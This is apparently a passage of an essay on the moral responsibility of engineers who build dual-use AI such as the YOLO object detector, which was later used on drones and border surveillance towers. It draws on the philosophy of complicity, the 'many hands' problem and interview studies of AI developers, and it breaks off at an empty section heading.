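# How engineers who build dual-use AI understand their responsibility for its use

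## Dual-use AI and the people who build it

Dual-use AI is AI that can serve both civilian purposes and military, surveillance or seriously harmful ones. A program that finds objects in camera images can count zebras in a national park, check parts on an assembly line, or detect people crossing a border. The engineers who write such programs work in universities, arms companies, cloud-computing businesses and the few laboratories that train the most capable AI models. Many of them never meet the soldiers, police officers or officials who use their work. Downstream use is what customers, governments or other developers do with a system after its builders hand it on.

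Scientists were debating their responsibility for how others used their work long before modern AI. In 1947 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote that he did not expect to publish any more work that might "do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) recounts that he wanted colleagues to know this so that they could decide for themselves. Wiener could act on his decision because he had not yet published the ideas, an option engineers no longer have once their code is on thousands of other people's machines.

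### Older dual-use technologies

Nuclear physics is the standard example of dual use, since the same chain reaction drives power stations and bombs. Knowing the physics is not enough to build a bomb, which also needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large plants that inspectors can visit, and governments control the material. Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, requires no such material. It is mathematics and software, and copying it costs nothing. The United States once restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but dropped most of those restrictions around 2000. A cryptographer does at least know that the product will hide messages, whether for a bank or a criminal gang.

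Once developers publish AI software, it can be copied as easily as encryption, and its function can still change. A downstream engineer can train it on new examples to recognize things its first builders never had in mind. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, contrast AI with engines, lasers and aircraft. They point out that flight technology can carry a missile but, unlike AI, cannot help design the missile, merge the readings of several sensors or coordinate the strike. They conclude that AI differs in kind from every earlier technology that moved from civilian to military use. That is probably too strong, since electricity and the microchip also spread into every branch of industry and every army. They have better evidence that adapting civilian AI for military use takes little work. Palantir, an American data-analysis contractor, demonstrated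 a battlefield assistant that ran on an adapted version of an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks found no sign that EleutherAI had designed the model for conflict.

Military money can also pay for humanitarian work. NATO has funded research on finding buried landmines with computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, note that the same systems could help clear mines from farmland after a war or from an advancing army's path during one.

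### From a research paper to a border tower

An AI supply chain is the sequence of research, software libraries, models, integration and deployment that produces an AI product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman et al., 2025) describes such chains as "networks of outsourced models, data, and tooling". Earlier steps are called upstream and later ones downstream. The object detector YOLO ("You Only Look Once") shows how many separate people one chain can involve.

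Joseph Redmon, then a graduate student at the University of Washington, developed YOLO with his adviser Ali Farhadi and others. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes the third version. The network lays grids of three sizes over an image and proposes three boxes for each cell. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, one score for whether it holds an object, and 80 scores for what the object might be. The 80 categories, including "person", come from COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. The network processed a small image in 22 milliseconds, a rate of about 45 images a second, which is fast enough for live video.

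The two researchers put all their code online. In a section headed "What This All Means", they joked uneasily about who pays for computer vision, and a footnote disclosed funding from the US Office of Naval Research and Google. They wrote that researchers should "at least consider the harm our work might be doing".

Other programmers then made the detector easier to use. Erik Linder-Norén rewrote YOLOv3 for PyTorch, a popular toolkit for neural networks. Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, started from that version in 2019 and built a library that now includes much newer ones. Ultralytics reports over 250 million downloads of its models. Under its *Responsible Use Policy*, a customer who wants a commercial licence for military work, police tracking of individuals or large-scale surveillance must pass a review before signing. People who use the free open-source version don't sign a commercial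 contract and remain responsible for their own use. Ultralytics can end their licence for breaking its rules only if it learns about the project.

The next party is the integrator, a company that assembles parts from several suppliers into a working system for a particular customer. IBM sells a program called Maximo Visual Inspection, mostly to factories to spot faulty goods, and lists YOLOv3 among the models that the program can run on a computer near the camera. According to The Intercept's *Google Is Helping the Trump Administration Deploy AI Along the Mexican Border* (2025), which drew on federal contract documents, US Customs and Border Protection planned to add the IBM program to 50 older surveillance towers in Arizona, with up to 100 cameras. Engineers at four companies had a part in the plan. Elbit, an Israeli defence contractor, had supplied the towers. IBM and a smaller firm, Equitus,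 provided the image analysis, and Google's cloud service was to store the video and host the Equitus software.

The Intercept's account does not name the detection model on the Arizona towers. It may be YOLOv3, the model from Redmon's paper, or another model that IBM supports, but no one has shown that the towers use YOLOv3.

The categories change between research and deployment. A speaker quoted in Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border* (2026) described a supplier whose models tell a cow from a person, and a person with a long rifle from "a person with a backpack that's full of potential contraband". COCO has separate categories for people and backpacks. Someone downstream decided to treat the two together as a sign of smuggling, and that decision did more to make the system a border system than anything in the original paper. Fortune (2026)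 reported in July that the Trump administration was swiftly building more towers as part of a "smart wall" that also includes steel fencing, sensors and cameras.

Google's part shows that a company's position in the chain does not determine how much control it keeps. In 2020 Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, assured employees that the company was not working on immigration enforcement at the southern border. Five years later Jim Kelly, an executive in Google's public-sector business, told The Intercept that Google was not on the contract, and that customers could buy its off-the-shelf computing much as they might use a mobile network. The reporters replied that the cameras would need a constant connection to Google's servers, which Google could cut. Redmon cannot cut off people who downloaded the code, because they have their own copies.

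Developers also train object-detection models for military drones. In *Training YOLO Models for Real-Time Object Detection on UAV*, a study from the Kyiv-Mohyla Academy in Ukraine, Tymofii Solovei (2025) trained a very small YOLO model to run on a drone's onboard computer and find tanks and armoured vehicles. Solovei added pictures of civilians and civilian vehicles to the training data to address ethical concerns. Root Nation's *How 19-Year-Old Ukrainian Is Developing Computer Vision System for FPV Drones* profiles a developer who gave himself 48 hours to train two models with the Ultralytics library. Companies keep such models current with footage from their own battlefield operations or from social media, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that more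 than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones.

### Causing, blame, duty and felt responsibility

In a 2018 talk, Redmon said he had been "horrified" to learn that the US Army used his algorithms to help drones track targets, according to *Code No Evil*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. In February 2020 he announced that he had given up computer-vision research because of its military applications and privacy concerns. Within months, two other developers had published the fourth and fifth versions of YOLO, according to Jack Clark's *Import AI 201* (2020).

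Whether Redmon was responsible for the drones depends on what "responsible" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* mentions several notions that overlap with responsibility, four of which matter here: causality, blameworthiness, liability and the duties of a role.

Causing an outcome is the weakest sense in which someone can be responsible for it. Under the usual test, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) sets out in *Designing Responsibility*, a person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without that person's actions. Passing the test makes someone one cause among many but doesn't show how much that person mattered. It is not clear that Redmon passes, because the YOLOv3 paper compares the detector with rivals of similar accuracy that the Army could have used.

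Thompson adds that people are to blame for a harm only if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion, though negligent or deliberate ignorance does not excuse them. Trusilo and Danks imagine a machine that kills a stranger whenever someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A person who breathes at that rate without knowing about the machine has caused a death, but nobody would blame them for it. For Trusilo and Danks, blame depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, and it is disputed whether builders of civilian AI could reasonably have foreseen the harms it is used to cause.

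A person can have a duty to prevent future harm without having caused any. The Ultralytics employee who reviews a military contract has this duty because it is part of the job. Thompson wants organizations to create more jobs like this, in which people watch for structural faults and are held responsible if they fail to correct them.

Felt responsibility is a person's own sense of being answerable for an outcome, whether or not others would hold them answerable. Because it is a psychological fact, researchers can learn about it by asking people, but a survey can't establish who deserves blame. *Code No Evil* quotes a post by Redmon, who plainly felt responsible and wrote that he had quit after seeing "the impact my work was having". An engineer who played a far more direct part in a strike might feel no responsibility.

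Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) collected replies to Redmon, which were mostly about duty. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto thought that predicting the social effects of AI took special expertise, and that authors should leave it to experts. Redmon called this "a really bad argument". Kevin Zakka, a student at Stanford, suggested that Redmon could have used his standing in the field to raise awareness instead of leaving. Redmon has since returned to research and builds environmental models at the institute Ai2.

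### The problem of many hands

Philosophers use the phrase "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that no one of them seems responsible for it. The phrase comes from Thompson's (1980) article on government, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many officials shape a policy in different ways, so it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual remedies were to hold the person at the top of the hierarchy responsible or to spread responsibility over the whole group. Thompson rejected both as distortions and argued for judging each person by what that person had caused and chosen. In the 2017 restatement, he conceded that even after investigators have given every individual a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to less than the harm.

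Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a computerized society*. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

When many hands contribute to an outcome, it can happen that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, or that several people each answer for some feature of the outcome and nobody answers for the whole. The border towers look more like the second case. Redmon and Farhadi chose to publish, Ultralytics wrote the licence terms, somebody picked the categories, and the border agency decides what its officers do when the software reports a person.

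Thompson's officials also had a common superior who could in principle call them all to account, whereas no single manager oversees Redmon, Jocher and the staff of IBM. Hopkins and colleagues add that AI supply chains lack the established practices that other industries use to trace a fault to its source and correct it. Engineers may feel even less responsible because software is modular, built from separate parts that people can make and use without knowing how the other parts work.

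### Three groups of engineers

Engineers at defence and surveillance firms, such as Anduril, Elbit or Palantir, know from the start that armies, police forces or border agencies will use what they make. The open questions for them are which customers and which uses. General technology companies such as Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon sell mainly to civilians, and an engineer there may learn from a newspaper that a product has gone to a military customer. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff cannot list a model's downstream uses in advance, and some worry about catastrophes as well as particular customers. University researchers and open-source volunteers, like Redmon and Linder-Norén, work outside these three groups, but all three often use what they produce.

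The groups overlap. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Google. Garcia and Katirai examined 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer-vision conferences between 2004 and 2024. They found military ties for 136 of them and surveillance ties for another 70, or 44% in total. Only a small proportion of these 206 sponsors made such work their main business, and roughly a third did not advertise it. The 44% is a share of organizations, so a large company with one army contract counts the same as a missile manufacturer, and it doesn't measure how many engineers work on military products. It suggests that many people in the field work for an employer with military or police customers and could easily not know it.

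### What interviews, surveys and public cases can show

Interviews are the best way to learn how engineers reason. An interviewer can ask engineers why it does or does not trouble them that their factory software is used on a border tower, and can follow up when the answer is vague. But twenty or thirty interviews are too few to show how common a view is, and people who agree to discuss ethics with a stranger have probably thought about it more than their colleagues. They may also make their reasoning sound more coherent than it was at the time.

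Surveys can measure opinions if the people who respond resemble those who don't. They are weaker evidence of how people act, because respondents can say they would refuse a hypothetical contract without facing any consequences.

Resignations, open letters and leaks show what people did when they risked losing something. Redmon gave up work he said he loved, which is stronger evidence of conviction than a survey answer. But the public hears of such cases because someone spoke out, so this evidence leaves out colleagues who had the same doubts and kept quiet, as well as those who had no doubts.

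All of this evidence is scarcest for defence and surveillance staff. Security clearances and confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell a researcher, so those who do talk tend to have left or to have employers who approve of what they will say. Outsiders often cannot find out what a firm has built. Garcia and Katirai turned to conference sponsorship because there is usually too little public data to trace a technology to its end product unless an insider blows the whistle. General technology companies can be secretive too. Emails leaked in 2018 showed efforts at Google to hide its role in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for detecting objects in drone footage. Contracts and sponsor lists can show that a company supplied an army, but not what its engineers thought of the work.

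## Whether builders answer for what others do with their work

Philosophers usually decide whether someone is morally responsible for a harm by asking whether the person helped to cause it, knew of it or could have foreseen it, had any control over it, and acted freely. For engineers, the answers depend heavily on the job. One engineer might write a general library for tracking objects in video and put it online for free. Another might retrain a face-matching model on a police department's photographs so that officers can identify suspects. A third might work as an integrator at a defence contractor, connecting an object detector to the targeting system of an armed drone.

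### Four conditions of responsibility

The library author's causal contribution is real but easy to replace, since most users would have found another library. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, argue that some contributions to other people's wrongdoing are worse than others. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, calls a contribution essential if the harm could not have happened without it in any closely similar situation, and potentially essential if it was necessary on only some of the paths by which the harm could have happened. Contributions late in the causal chain count more than early ones. The integrator's work comes just before the strike, and this drone cannot pick out targets without it. The police adapter's contribution falls between these two. The department could have hired another firm, but its officers act on matches from this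 model.

The integrator has read the contract and knows what the system is for. The adapter knows the customer and usually knows the field. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that the companies that train large models often lack the sector-specific knowledge that adapters have. An adapter can also raise the risk by accident, by making a legitimate improvement that helps someone do harm. The library author can foresee that some army will try the code, but not which army or what it will use the code for.

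Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, would hold even the library author responsible. His theory of distributed moral responsibility, as described in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), by default assigns full responsibility for an outcome to everyone who causally contributed to it, whatever they intended. The paper then examines whether toolmakers can foresee and prevent misuse well enough to be culpable. Floridi's rule makes more sense for deciding who must help put things right than for assigning blame, because it starts by treating the library author and the drone's operator alike.

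Builders also differ in how much control they have. The author had complete control until publication and has almost none afterwards. The adapter can set how close a match must be before the software reports it, but cannot make an officer check the result. The integrator can require a human to confirm each target or omit that step, but a commander still decides whether to launch.

Volunteers are free not to publish a library, but employees are under more pressure. The summary of Lepora and Goodin compares an engineer whose employer threatens to fire her unless she helps build an oppressive system with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. Both are complicit. Coercion clears the teller of blame, but it probably does not clear the engineer to the same degree. Losing her job would harm her seriously if her visa depended on it, but much less if she had other offers.

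The integrator therefore meets all four conditions for whatever the system does as designed. Whether the integrator has done wrong depends on whether the strikes are wrong. The philosopher Forge argues that weapons research is morally wrong and unjustified. But a Ukrainian engineer who thinks the country is defending itself justly could accept full responsibility for a drone and be proud of it.

### Complicity

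Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Lepora and Goodin's précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes it from cooperation, in which people commit the wrong jointly and each bears full responsibility as a co-principal. In the examples from *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to later harms and may be blameless. Consultants who customize and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. Someone who adapts the technology for the police could be in either position, depending on what the police are doing and how far that person has adopted their plan.

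The same summary gives the authors' method as an equation:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame that a complicit person deserves. RF, the responsibility factor, combines how voluntary the act was with how much the person knew about their contribution and its wrongness. BF is the badness of the main wrong, CF the size of the contribution, and SP the extent to which the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. If RF is zero, as it is for the teller, so is the blame. If SP is zero, some blame can remain, so privately disliking the weapon does not by itself excuse an integrator. Nobody has units for these quantities, so the equation is best read as a list of what matters and how the items interact. The second term looks wrong because it leaves out BF, so sharing the purpose of a petty fraud adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre.

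Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, holds that people can be accountable for a harm even if their own contribution made no difference to it. In *Complicitous Accountability* (2010) he treats every participant in the bombing of Dresden as implicated in the firestorm, because each intended to take part in the raid. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, describes two common assumptions that Kutz rejects for group action: that people are accountable only for harms they made a difference to, and only for events they control. If both were true, every member of a large enough bomber fleet could escape accountability for the damage it did.

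Two of Kutz's cases are close to dual-use AI. In one, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines as well as consumer products. Kutz holds the engineer complicit for continuing to work there, even if the engineer has doubts about the company's aims. In the other, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does Defense Department-funded research in a university laboratory on a technology with likely military uses. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. By that reasoning, the Navy funding that Redmon and Farhadi disclosed would implicate them more than the downloads by strangers, with whom they shared no project.

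Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies on psychology. Kutz claims that Miriam could not sincerely keep up her narrow description of her job, but some people are good enough at deceiving themselves to do so. Pauer-Studer proposes asking instead whether the description is coherent, given the rules and aims that define the organization and the person's role in it. This test is better because an engineer at a missile company who claims to do "just computer vision" is wrong about the job, however sincere the claim. It helps less with a cloud-computing company, whose aims are so general that almost any description of a job would fit them.

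### The tool is neutral

Engineers who reject responsibility for downstream use have several arguments to choose from. The most familiar one runs as follows:

1. A tool is neither good nor bad in itself, and its effects depend on how people use it.
2. Whoever chooses a harmful use is responsible for the harm.
3. If the user is responsible, the maker is not.

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the first premise in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), arguing that a design can favour some people over others before anyone decides how to use it. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers, which hurt small farmers although nobody had misused it or meant to ruin them. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could afford one. The number of growers fell from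 about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the end of the decade an estimated 32,000 jobs had gone.

Winner distinguished the decision to build a machine at all from later decisions about its features, which can matter as much. The supplier made one of these later decisions when it trained its border-surveillance models to pick out people with backpacks. General-purpose code leaves more such decisions to others, so the first premise is closest to true for the library author, but it is false for the integrator, whose system exists to select targets.

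Bruno Latour, a French sociologist, would have qualified the second premise. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes his response to the American debate over whether guns kill people or people do. He attributed the action to the combination of person and gun, and the paper concludes that responsibility must be traced through everyone who contributed to that combination. Similarly, a police officer who sees one face at the top of a ranked list, with a score of 97% beside it, makes a different kind of choice about whom to question than an officer with a folder of photographs.

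The third premise is the weakest because it treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, so that the maker has less of it when the user has more. Blomberg, a philosopher, discusses a case in which Stringer's testimony leads Omar to kill Mouzone. Omar acts intentionally and is to blame, but Blomberg argues that Stringer can be to blame for the killing too. Stringer's guilt is easier to establish than most toolmakers' because he intended a particular death. Still, the case shows that a person's free choice doesn't automatically end the responsibility of others whose earlier actions led to it.

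### Someone else would build it anyway

Here the engineer admits that the work may do harm but denies that refusing would help:

1. If I turn down the work, someone else will do it.
2. The result will then be the same whether I refuse or not.
3. It is not wrong to do something that makes no difference to the result.

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that doing harmful work makes no difference if someone else would do it anyway. His example is a scientist who uses this argument to justify taking a job developing chemical weapons.

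When an engineer leaves a project, someone else often does continue the work, as others did with YOLO after Redmon left. But replacements are seldom identical. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, measures a worker's effect by subtracting what the replacement would have done. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next-best applicant would have saved nine, the worker makes a difference of one life a week. A weapons programme might need a year to replace an engineer with rare skills but no time to replace an ordinary programmer.

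Glover concentrated on the second premise. The scientist who refuses is free to do something more useful, which the rival applicant might not have done. A refusal on principle also makes such work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover used "spirals" for cases where the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. One refusal can encourage another, though he admitted that it is hard to predict where a spiral starts. These side effects don't always settle the matter, since an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence and a strong reason to accept.

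If the third premise held without exception, it would excuse a contract killer whose client would otherwise hire someone else. Glover noticed this, but as a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, he found it hard to say what was wrong with the premise. He considered a rule from a speech by Alexander Solzhenitsyn: the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through me. He suspected that people who follow this rule care too much about keeping their own hands clean, and that others suffer for it. He also thought that admiration for people who bravely refuse leads others to assume that refusing was right, when a person can show fine character in making a mistake.

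MacAskill goes further than Glover and defends some controversial jobs. He imagines a graduate who works for an oil company, does no more damage there than her replacement would have done, and gives much of her salary to charity. Her taking the job leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. He includes the arms industry among the controversial careers, but his argument applies poorly to the integrator. A different engineer would build a detector with different errors, which would endanger different people, so some are worse off than they would have been. MacAskill accepts such harm when it is an unintended side effect of a much greater good. A targeting system is meant to harm the people it targets, so the harm to them, at least, does not meet that condition.

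Someone choosing a career can reasonably consider whether another person would do the same work in their place. This is a much less convincing excuse afterwards, when the question is who did the work.

### A worse actor would build it

Sometimes the likely replacement is more dangerous, and refusing would then make matters worse. Bernard Williams invented the case of George, who opposes chemical weapons and receives an offer from a factory that makes them. If he declines, the job will go to someone who will pursue it with far more zeal. The physicist Leo Szilard faced a similar choice between countries. According to Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, he pressed for research on an atomic bomb from 1935 until 1942 because he feared that German scientists would build one for the Nazis. The argument needs three premises:

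1. If we do not build the technology, a worse actor will, or will build it first.
2. Having it ourselves will reduce the harm that this actor can do.
3. We will use it better, and will go on doing so.

Szilard had good reason to believe the first premise, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But the premise was mistaken in the sense that mattered, since Germany never came close to building a bomb. People who fear a rival usually know little about the rival's progress, and their employers often benefit from the fear.

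Deterrence supports the second premise. Glover pointed out that a country in a nuclear standoff might reason that universal disarmament would be best, and so disarm alone and be destroyed. But weapons programmes can also escalate as each side speeds up in response to the other's work. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a panel at which the head of an AI targeting company announced, "we're the peace activists!" Schwarz objects to the assumption that responsible powers will naturally use AI weapons responsibly if they acquire them.

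The third premise concerns what an institution will do for years after the engineer has finished, which is a lot for an engineer to promise. The Manhattan Project shows the risk of relying on it. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, although Japan had not been the reason for building them. Szilard could not stop it. Individuals change too. MacAskill concedes that idealistic people in lucrative professions can pick up their colleagues' values, and he suggests public pledges as a safeguard.

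An insider can at least try to slow the work down. MacAskill's example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories inefficiently and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. His case shows that the argument for taking a job to keep out someone worse can succeed. But Schindler could see whom he was saving, which an engineer who joins a weapons programme to restrain it usually cannot. Glover considered a weapons scientist who works just hard enough to avoid dismissal, and worried that someone who lies all day at work will have trouble staying honest elsewhere.

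### My share is too small to matter

A person in a team of several hundred may admit that the product does harm and deny that any noticeable part of it comes from them. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), in the journal AI and Society, discusses such appeals to the problem of many hands among AI developers. As an argument:

1. My contribution makes only a tiny difference to anyone.
2. A difference too small for anyone to notice is not a harm.
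3. So my contribution does no harm.

Glover answered the second premise with a story. A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes one bean from every bowl, which still gives him a hundred beans. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so by the second premise no bandit has done any harm, although the village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it rather than none of it.

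In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit made the same point with an example about torture. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Each press adds on average a thousandth of each victim's total pain, so every torturer causes as much pain as fully torturing one person. The same arithmetic applies to surveillance. If a thousand engineers each make an equal improvement to a camera network that tracks a million people, each engineer adds a thousandth of the intrusion on every person, which is equivalent to the whole intrusion on a thousand people. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore such effects, but found his three main arguments "highly questionable", including the argument that pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice.

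The arithmetic works only if harm rises gradually with each contribution. Glover contrasted this with voting, where a sharp threshold decides the result, so one more vote for a candidate who is far ahead changes nothing. Some engineering also has thresholds. If a drone's detector is already good enough for an army to buy, improving it further may not affect the purchase, though it may still affect whom the drone hits.

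Redundant contributions are harder to judge. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed, neither shooter changed the outcome. Parfit argued in 1984 that each can still act wrongly because of what they do together. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he withdrew this claim, writing "I now believe that the mistake was mine". *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports that Frank Jackson saw no mistake in ignoring what a group does together, while Eggleston thought this was a mistake but that Parfit's correction would make mere participation matter morally. Kutz accepts that consequence. An engineer whose work duplicated a colleague's remains a hard case for anyone who judges acts only by their results.

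### Foreseeable use in conflict

Trusilo and Danks judge engineers' responsibility by what they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never intended to take part in a war. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. They argue that any AI developer can foresee the use of civilian systems in conflict. Ukraine has used Clearview AI's commercial face recognition to identify dead soldiers and Russian infiltrators. In 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company used their own model to design 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, to show that it could be done. They conclude that civilian developers bear "prima facie" responsibility, which stands unless something defeats it.

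A hammer manufacturer can also foresee that some customer will hit someone, and few people blame the manufacturer. Trusilo and Danks raise this objection and answer that AI is useful across nearly every kind of conflict operation. But this shows only that developers can foresee armies using AI somehow, not that they can foresee a particular customer using a particular model to choose targets. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) offers a way to grade responsibility in such cases. The maker of a fair die chose the odds but not any particular roll, and is culpable for the odds if a reasonable alternative design or a warning would have made bad results less likely. On that view, the library author is responsible for careless design and missing warnings, and the police adapter is responsible for much more.

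Trusilo and Danks propose three measures by which developers can reduce or even eliminate their responsibility:

- Before release, panels of amateurs and of experts try the system on the same tasks, for example college students and experienced military commanders planning an operation. If the system brings the students close to the commanders, it has given untrained people a dangerous ability.
- Developers hide a watermark in the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, and another in its outputs. They can then recognize their model inside someone else's product, or check suspicious material against a restricted clearinghouse.
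- Companies monitor how customers use their systems and report conflict-related activity through a channel that the government runs.

In a worked example, activists report election disinformation to a clearinghouse. A company recognizes its own watermark, then restricts access to the model and updates its tests.

These measures suit a company that runs a model on its own servers. The library author can do some testing, but cannot monitor copies on other people's machines. Trusilo and Danks knew of no existing watermark of the kind they wanted for weights, though they saw no obvious technical barrier to one. The measures also cannot eliminate responsibility in every case. A company that runs the tests, learns that its model helps amateurs plan attacks and releases it anyway is more to blame than one that never tested, because it knew about the danger. The paper does not cover systems built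 for security purposes from the start, so the drone integrator cannot use its measures to discharge responsibility.

### When the customer's work is classified

If engineers have a duty to foresee how their work will be used, they also have some duty to find out how it is used, but military and intelligence customers often forbid them to know. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so an engineer without a security clearance has no duty to find out which building a drone struck last night.

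Of the three measures, only the testing clearly works under secrecy, because developers can do it before delivery. Tracing a model by the watermark in its weights requires access to the deployed system, which Trusilo and Danks suggest a government investigation might obtain. But if the government is the user, it would have to investigate itself. Reporting has the same problem, because the reports would go to the customer or its close colleagues. Monitoring fails if the customer runs the model on a closed network that sends the developer no records.

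The duty remains, but most of it has to be met before the company signs the contract. At that stage the company can learn who the customer is, what the law allows that customer to do, how it has behaved in public cases, and who oversees it. The company can also ask what general uses the customer intends, and insist that someone with a security clearance, from outside the unit using the system, check that the actual uses match. If the customer refuses, the company can decline to sell. If the company signs anyway, it has chosen to remain ignorant, and Thompson's point that deliberate ignorance is no excuse applies. An individual engineer usually has no say in the contract, but can ask what arrangements exist and weigh the answer when deciding whether to work on the project.

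The best reply is that democracies keep military secrets for good reasons, and that an engineer may trust elected officials, courts and inspectors to oversee what the public cannot see. That trust is reasonable if those bodies have access and have used it to stop abuses. But if they have repeatedly failed to stop abuses, an engineer can foresee that they may fail again, even without knowing any classified details.

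Secrecy affects the three engineers differently. It changes very little for the library author, who never knew the users. The engineer who adapted the software for police may not be told the details of a confidential investigation, but can still ask how many matches turned out to be wrong, since that figure need not identify anyone. The engineer who integrated it into the drone probably has a clearance and may know exactly what the drone does. That knowledge brings responsibility, but the law may forbid telling anyone outside the programme, so the engineer can do little beyond raising the problem with superiors or leaving.

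## How dividing software into parts weakens felt responsibility

Secrecy prevents some engineers from learning how customers use their work, but ordinary software practice leaves many others just as uninformed. Since the 1970s, programmers have divided large systems into modules. A programmer who needs to find faces in photographs can call a face-detection module that returns a set of boxes. The programmer can use it without knowing how it finds the faces, and its author does not need to know why anybody is looking for them. Engineers call this "information hiding" and consider it good practice because it reduces the number of details each person has to keep in mind.

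*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) examines how dividing software into parts affects engineers' sense of responsibility, using interviews with 27 people who built AI in industry, universities and open-source projects. Participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that preventing it was a job for someone outside their team.

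The researchers recruited participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals from people they had already recruited. The group included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, and also four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. They lived on four continents, and all but one were men. Most interviews lasted an hour. The researchers wrote a memo after each interview. Widder also kept a running memo on the themes that emerged, and the two researchers discussed them every week.

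### Top, middle and bottom of the chain

Participants believed that their control over harm grew as their work came closer to a specific use. A general method can be used in almost anything, whereas a finished surveillance system at one power plant has only a few possible uses, so whoever installs it can more easily see what might go wrong. Yet even people working close to a specific use passed responsibility on to others, though by this reasoning they should have felt more of it than people developing general methods.

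At the top, an academic researcher described a procedure his team had developed for optimizing machine-learning models and called its applications "potentially endless". The only misuses he could think of were those that apply to any machine learning. Widder and Nafus object that this leaves out his own contribution, because optimizing a harmful model with his procedure would make it more effective.

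One participant high in the chain compared their position to that of a manufacturer who sells a pipe-making machine to a customer, who then turns the pipe into gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," the participant said. People who call technology neutral usually compare themselves with a gunmaker, so this engineer's comparison is one step further removed from the weapon. It suits a published algorithm fairly well, but it suits a maintained software library less well because the library's developers keep releasing updates, answering users' questions and deciding which tasks to make easy.

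An engineer in the middle of the chain combined open-source components into demonstrations of machine translation and published them for others to build on. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he had not written it. He also did not think it was his job to correct biased translations. He said that people looked at his demonstrations for speed and accuracy, and that any engineer working on machine translation would know about bias. He believed the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. He sometimes described his own choices without mentioning himself, as in "the data input was taken from official available sources". Widder and Nafus did not think he was trying to excuse himself. He had opened the interview by apologizing that his project was too simple to be much help to research on ethics.

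A technical lead at a company that provided virtual-reality services to defence clients said he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" because programme managers acted as a "buffer" between the engineers and the users. Colleagues sometimes pulled him into conversations with customers, and the company was changing its process to prevent that. "I'm not involved, because frankly, I shouldn't be," he said. Widder and Nafus point out that with such a buffer, an engineer who objected to training drone pilots would not have to know much about it.

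The technical lead cared about the rest of the chain. He distrusted Facebook, which owned the headset platform his software ran on, and he said his company would always screen its customers to some degree. He had left only the contact with users to his colleagues. The division of labour inside the company explains his attitude better than distance along the chain does, because the company dealt directly with its customers.

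### Losing sight of the use

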